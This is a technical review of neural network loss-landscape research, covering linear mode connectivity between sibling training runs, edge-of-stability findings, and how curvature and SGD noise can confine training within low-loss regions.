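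This property limits the error on the line. If both networks classify an example correctly, the correct label has the highest score in each, and so also in any weighted sum of the two. The blended network can therefore be wrong only where at least one endpoint is wrong. If each endpoint's error is at most ε, the error on the line is at most 2ε. For two networks with 8% error, this bound is 16%, which is much weaker than the near-zero barriers seen in experiments.

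Zhou and colleagues give two conditions that together produce the property. The first is that ReLU acts almost linearly on the two networks' signals, as it does when each neuron is active in both networks or inactive in both. To see the other, let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of one layer and H₁ and H₂ the features entering it. Blending both gives

(1−α)W₁H₁ + αW₂H₂ − α(1−α)(W₁−W₂)(H₁−H₂).

The last term is the only departure from linear interpolation. It vanishes if the weights are equal, if the features are equal, or if the weight differences have no effect on the feature differences. Zhou and colleagues measured the third case in linearly connected networks. Weight matching reduces W₁−W₂ and activation matching reduces H₁−H₂, which may be one reason both methods work.

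The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues may be an extreme example, because their features could combine almost linearly even though the endpoints had little in common.

### Low loss with changing outputs

Different outputs can give the same average loss. For squared error, if outputs with error vector e change by Δ, the loss changes by the average of 2eΔ + Δ², and the two terms can cancel. Even when the original error is zero, a typical output change of 0.03 raises the loss by only 0.0009, which would be too small to see on most plots.

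In a preliminary experiment, Lanzillotta and Hofmann interpolated between sibling networks, small MNIST models that forked from a shared training run at various epochs and trained until epoch 500. They compared 16 fully connected pairs and 15 convolutional pairs. Most sibling pairs had low loss along the line, while independently trained networks had much larger barriers. On test images, the siblings' loss and classification error stayed stable along the line even though the outputs changed visibly. Later forks gave more similar outputs.

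Their criterion for low training loss was generous, since it allowed an excess of up to ten times the endpoints' mean loss. They measured output change as the average distance from the two endpoints' outputs, so it is positive even at the endpoints if their outputs differ.

Siblings shared many of the directions in which their outputs stay constant. But at most about 33% of the length of the difference between fully connected siblings, and 44% for convolutional ones, lay in these shared directions. The shared directions therefore can't explain most of the difference between siblings, and the low loss between them must have other causes as well.

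### What each observation supports

| Observation | What it supports | Further test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss rises above the chord | No convex basin contains both networks as they stand | Align and rescale the networks, then measure again |
| The loss stays near or below the chord | Blends of these two networks keep a low loss on this data | Measure parallel lines and blends of more than two networks |
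| A–B and B–C are flat | A curved low-loss path joins A and C through B | Measure the line from A to C |
| A barrier remains after alignment | This alignment did not find a flat line | Try other methods, and check that they can recover a known permutation |
| A curved path has low training loss | The two networks are not isolated from each other | Measure test loss, and the loss between neighboring points on the path |
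| A search for a curved path fails | Very little about whether one exists | Use another method and more seeds |
| Features interpolate linearly | The blended network combines features from both endpoints | Compare the endpoints' features directly |
| Two linearly connected networks are equally accurate | They perform equally well on this data | Compare outputs on each example, and randomize one attribute at a time |

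## Judging whether a flat line means a stable outcome

A flat line between sibling runs shows that SGD noise after the fork did not send them to different linearly connected regions. Researchers also use "stable" for two other properties of training, which a barrier does not measure. Noise can keep training from moving from one network to another even when the loss between them is flat.

### Three meanings of stability

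| Property | Question | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability to SGD noise | Do sibling runs end in the same linearly connected region? | The barrier between them at the end of training |
| Decay of perturbations | Does a small change to the weights shrink as training continues? | The distance between a changed and an unchanged copy |
| Stability of the optimizer | Can training continue at this learning rate without diverging? | The learning rate compared with the curvature |

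Siblings can stay linearly connected while the distance between them grows. Kwok and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier work, in which a student network started very close to a randomly initialized teacher and moved far away during training but stayed linearly connected to the teacher.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when a small difference between two copies shrinks to zero. Without SGD noise, the difference shrinks if the curvature is positive in every direction and the learning rate η is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Negative curvature makes the difference grow at any learning rate, as in the double well.

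In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found negative curvature throughout the pretraining of language models with 43 to 787 million weights, although after warmup it was at most about a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. Some small differences should therefore grow during pretraining, at least while they are small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

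The threshold 2/λ_max also determines whether gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss. For the loss ½hx² with h = 100, the threshold is 0.02. A learning rate of 0.021 multiplies x by −1.1 at every step, so training diverges even though the loss is convex and so has no barriers.

Real networks can keep training at this threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that λ_max rises to about 2/η during full-batch training and then stops rising, without the training diverging. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) defines this "edge of stability" as the state in which, on the local quadratic approximation, the optimizer would diverge at a slightly higher learning rate and converge at a slightly lower one.

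Cai and colleagues tested whether more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs were at the edge of stability. They simulated training on local quadratic approximations and found the learning rate at which each simulation diverged. Many checkpoints were at the edge, but runs with small batches were not, and other runs left it after a large enough drop in the learning rate.

Cai and colleagues also found that ResNet-20 trains at the edge of stability for much of the middle of training on CIFAR-10. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, the same architecture was already stable to SGD noise by that stage. The training settings differed, but the comparison suggests that a run can be at the edge of stability and still have no barrier between siblings branched from it.

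### Why noise can keep training off a flat path

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab explain how training can avoid part of a path even when the loss on it is constant. They use a valley with the loss

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The curvature of the walls at y is g(y). Without noise, a network on the floor stays where it is. We then add white noise of strength T to both coordinates. In real training, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

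1. At a fixed y, noise spreads x around the floor with variance T/g(y).
2. The slope of the loss along y is ½g′(y)x². Whenever x is not zero, this slope pushes the network toward smaller g, where the valley is wider.
3. If x changes much faster than y, we can replace x² with its average, T/g(y). The average force on y is then −½g′(y)T/g(y).
4. This is the force that an effective potential of V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y) would produce.

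In the long run, the chance of finding the network near y is proportional to exp(−V_eff/T), which equals 1/√g(y). Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves that chance.

Di Carlo and colleagues give the effective potential as T ln g, which would reduce the chance to a quarter. Their formula omits a factor of ½ that comes from the slope in step 2. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (Wei and Schwab, 2019) includes this factor in an earlier version of the argument. The direction of the effect is the same with or without it.

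In this model, the long-run odds don't depend on the noise strength, so more noise moves the network toward the wide part faster but doesn't raise its long-run chance of being there. If the loss L(y) varies along the floor, the chance of finding the network at y is proportional to exp(−L(y)/T)/√g(y), and more noise makes differences in loss matter less relative to differences in curvature. A fourfold rise in curvature has the same effect as a loss barrier of about 0.69T.

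Halving the chance would hardly confine a network, but a real network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If the curvature rises by only 10% in each of 100 directions, the chance falls by a factor of about 117.

### Curvature between independently trained networks

Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and connected them using Draxler and colleagues' AutoNEB method. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the endpoints, so there was no loss barrier. But the curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints, measured by either the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues).

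They estimated the trace from the Fisher information matrix, which uses only gradients. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) shows that this matrix equals the Hessian only under conditions that trained networks usually violate. However, the largest eigenvalue, computed from the Hessian itself, also rose, so the finding doesn't depend on the approximation.

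Another possible explanation is that the path-finding procedure acts like training at a lower learning rate, which tends to produce sharper solutions. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss levels off early on the path while the curvature keeps rising. Another reason to doubt this explanation is that the endpoints finished training at a learning rate of 0.00016, lower than the 0.001 used in the last AutoNEB cycle.

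To test whether curvature pushes training toward the endpoints, Di Carlo and colleagues started networks at points on one of the paths and trained them further. Ordinary SGD left the path, so they moved the network back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, because the network takes several steps to spread out across the valley.

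The networks drifted back toward the nearest endpoint, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as we would expect if noise caused it. Time in the learning-rate comparison was the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so larger steps alone don't explain the difference. The drift also appeared stronger with Adam and with momentum.

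In the toy model, the drift speed is proportional to T, so the time to return should be proportional to the batch size, but the measured time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. The rising loss near the endpoint may explain some of the difference, since it works against the drift and would stop it completely if the noise were low enough.

### Curvature between sibling runs

Sibling runs give a cleaner test because there is only one straight line between two networks, whereas AutoNEB can find many different paths. Di Carlo and colleagues forked a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at different epochs, trained the siblings to completion, and measured the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue along the line between them. The curvature rose and then fell along the line, as it did on the curved paths. As the fork moved later, the loss barrier faded before the curvature barrier did. ResNet-20 and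 ResNet-110 showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100.

For early forks, the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on the line was larger for the loss than for the curvature, and for later forks the reverse was true. The fork time at which the two ratios are equal has no clear meaning, because doubling the loss and doubling the curvature may not affect training equally. In the toy model, doubling the curvature in one direction is equivalent to a loss barrier of about 0.35T. A fair comparison would require estimating T and how many directions become steeper.

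The result suggests that two siblings with a flat loss line between them, though stable to SGD noise in the usual sense, may each sit in their own flatter part of the shared region, with steeper walls between them. If so, further training at the same noise level would seldom move one sibling to the other.

### How strong is the confinement?

Di Carlo and colleagues argue that curvature barriers make training extremely unlikely to cross between minima. But a run might fail to cross even if the curvature were constant, because vastly more directions lead away from the path than along it. Their projection step removes those other directions, so the experiment shows which way noise pushes a network along the path, but not how often an unconstrained run would turn back because of curvature. The projection itself might also cause some drift, since the path bends. Repeating the procedure with full-batch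 gradients would show how much drift remains without noise.

The measured curvature also depends on the choice of path. AutoNEB lowers the loss without trying to keep the curvature low, so flatter paths may exist between the same networks. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) combines curve fitting with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights surrounded by others with low loss. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods favor certain paths, but note that curvature changes in a similar way along AutoNEB paths and straight lines.

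Other evidence shows that noisy training can travel a long way through a low-loss valley. Wei and Schwab trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. At many points during training, they took a copy of the network and trained it without SGD noise until its loss was close to zero. They then joined these copies in a chain of short straight lines, with 2,700 points for the ResNet-18 and 4,020 for the VGG-16. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed near zero along the whole chain. A confined run can therefore keep moving. The theory predicts only that noise pushes it toward flatter parts of the valley.

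Even this prediction depends on the toy model's assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction. SGD noise is usually stronger where the loss is steeper. If C is the variance of the gradient noise in the steep direction, the variance of x is about ηC/(2g) for a small learning rate. When C is proportional to g, this variance no longer depends on g, and the force on y is proportional to g′(y). Wei and Schwab prove a general version for many steep directions, where equal noise tends to reduce the product of the curvatures and noise proportional to curvature tends to reduce their sum. Zhang and colleagues found that, within fully connected layers, the noise variance grows as the curvature to a power between 1 and 2. With one steep direction, the force still points toward the wider part of the valley.

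When there are several steep directions, noise can push the network toward higher total curvature. Suppose that moving forward along a path lowers one curvature by 1 and raises another by 3, and that the spread of the weights has variance 10v in the first direction and v in the second. The average loss from this spread falls by ½(10 − 3)v = 3.5v, so noise pushes the network forward even though the total curvature rises by 2.

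Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, reach a similar conclusion for deep linear networks. In their model, SGD tends toward solutions with the smallest gradient fluctuations. These are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is equal across outputs. If it is very unequal, training can settle at much sharper solutions. They found the same tendency in controlled experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers.

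The size of individual noisy steps is also uncertain. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews disputed evidence that SGD noise includes occasional very large jumps. If it does, training could escape a region much more easily than the toy model implies.

Di Carlo and colleagues experimented only with small image classifiers, but there is some related evidence from language models. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 170 million weights and found that, later in training, batches of about 0.5 million tokens led to wider valleys than batches of 7.8 million. This fits the idea that more noise favors flatter regions. But they measured width along a random direction from one network at a time, so their results can't show whether the curvature rises between two networks.

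### What to measure when claiming stability

The barrier between siblings is enough to support the claim that they reached the same linearly connected region. The broader claim that the outcome is stable requires three more measurements.

**Curvature along the line.** The loss curve shows only the curvature in the direction of the line, which is the one used in the second-order barrier formula. Confinement depends on the curvature across the line. A simple way to estimate it is to add independent random noise with standard deviation s to every weight and average the loss over several draws. For small s, the average loss rises by about ½s² times the trace of the Hessian. Using the same draws at every α makes the points easier to compare.

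The largest eigenvalue takes more computation, and it is often impractical for large language models because it requires second derivatives, which fast attention code lacks. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next update would raise the loss, and measure curvature as 2/η_c. Once the update direction is known, this takes about five or six evaluations of the loss. They applied the method to models with up to 7 billion weights. It measures curvature only along the update direction, so it can miss high curvature in a direction that contributes little to the update.

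A single late fork can't show when the outcome became stable. Measuring the loss and curvature barriers at several fork points shows whether both disappear or only the loss barrier does. Reports also need to include the learning rate and batch size, because both affect the noise in training.

The spawn-and-perturb method can test perturbations of several sizes and directions at each fork point. A final barrier near zero can mean that the perturbation is dying out or that the copies are moving apart within one linearly connected region. Recording the distance between the copies throughout training, along with the final barrier, distinguishes these cases, because the distance shrinks in the first and grows in the second.

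Kwok and colleagues checked that ordinary SGD noise also produced a barrier when a single perturbation did. Finding no barrier after one perturbation is weaker evidence that the outcome is stable, because SGD noise keeps acting on the weights until training ends.
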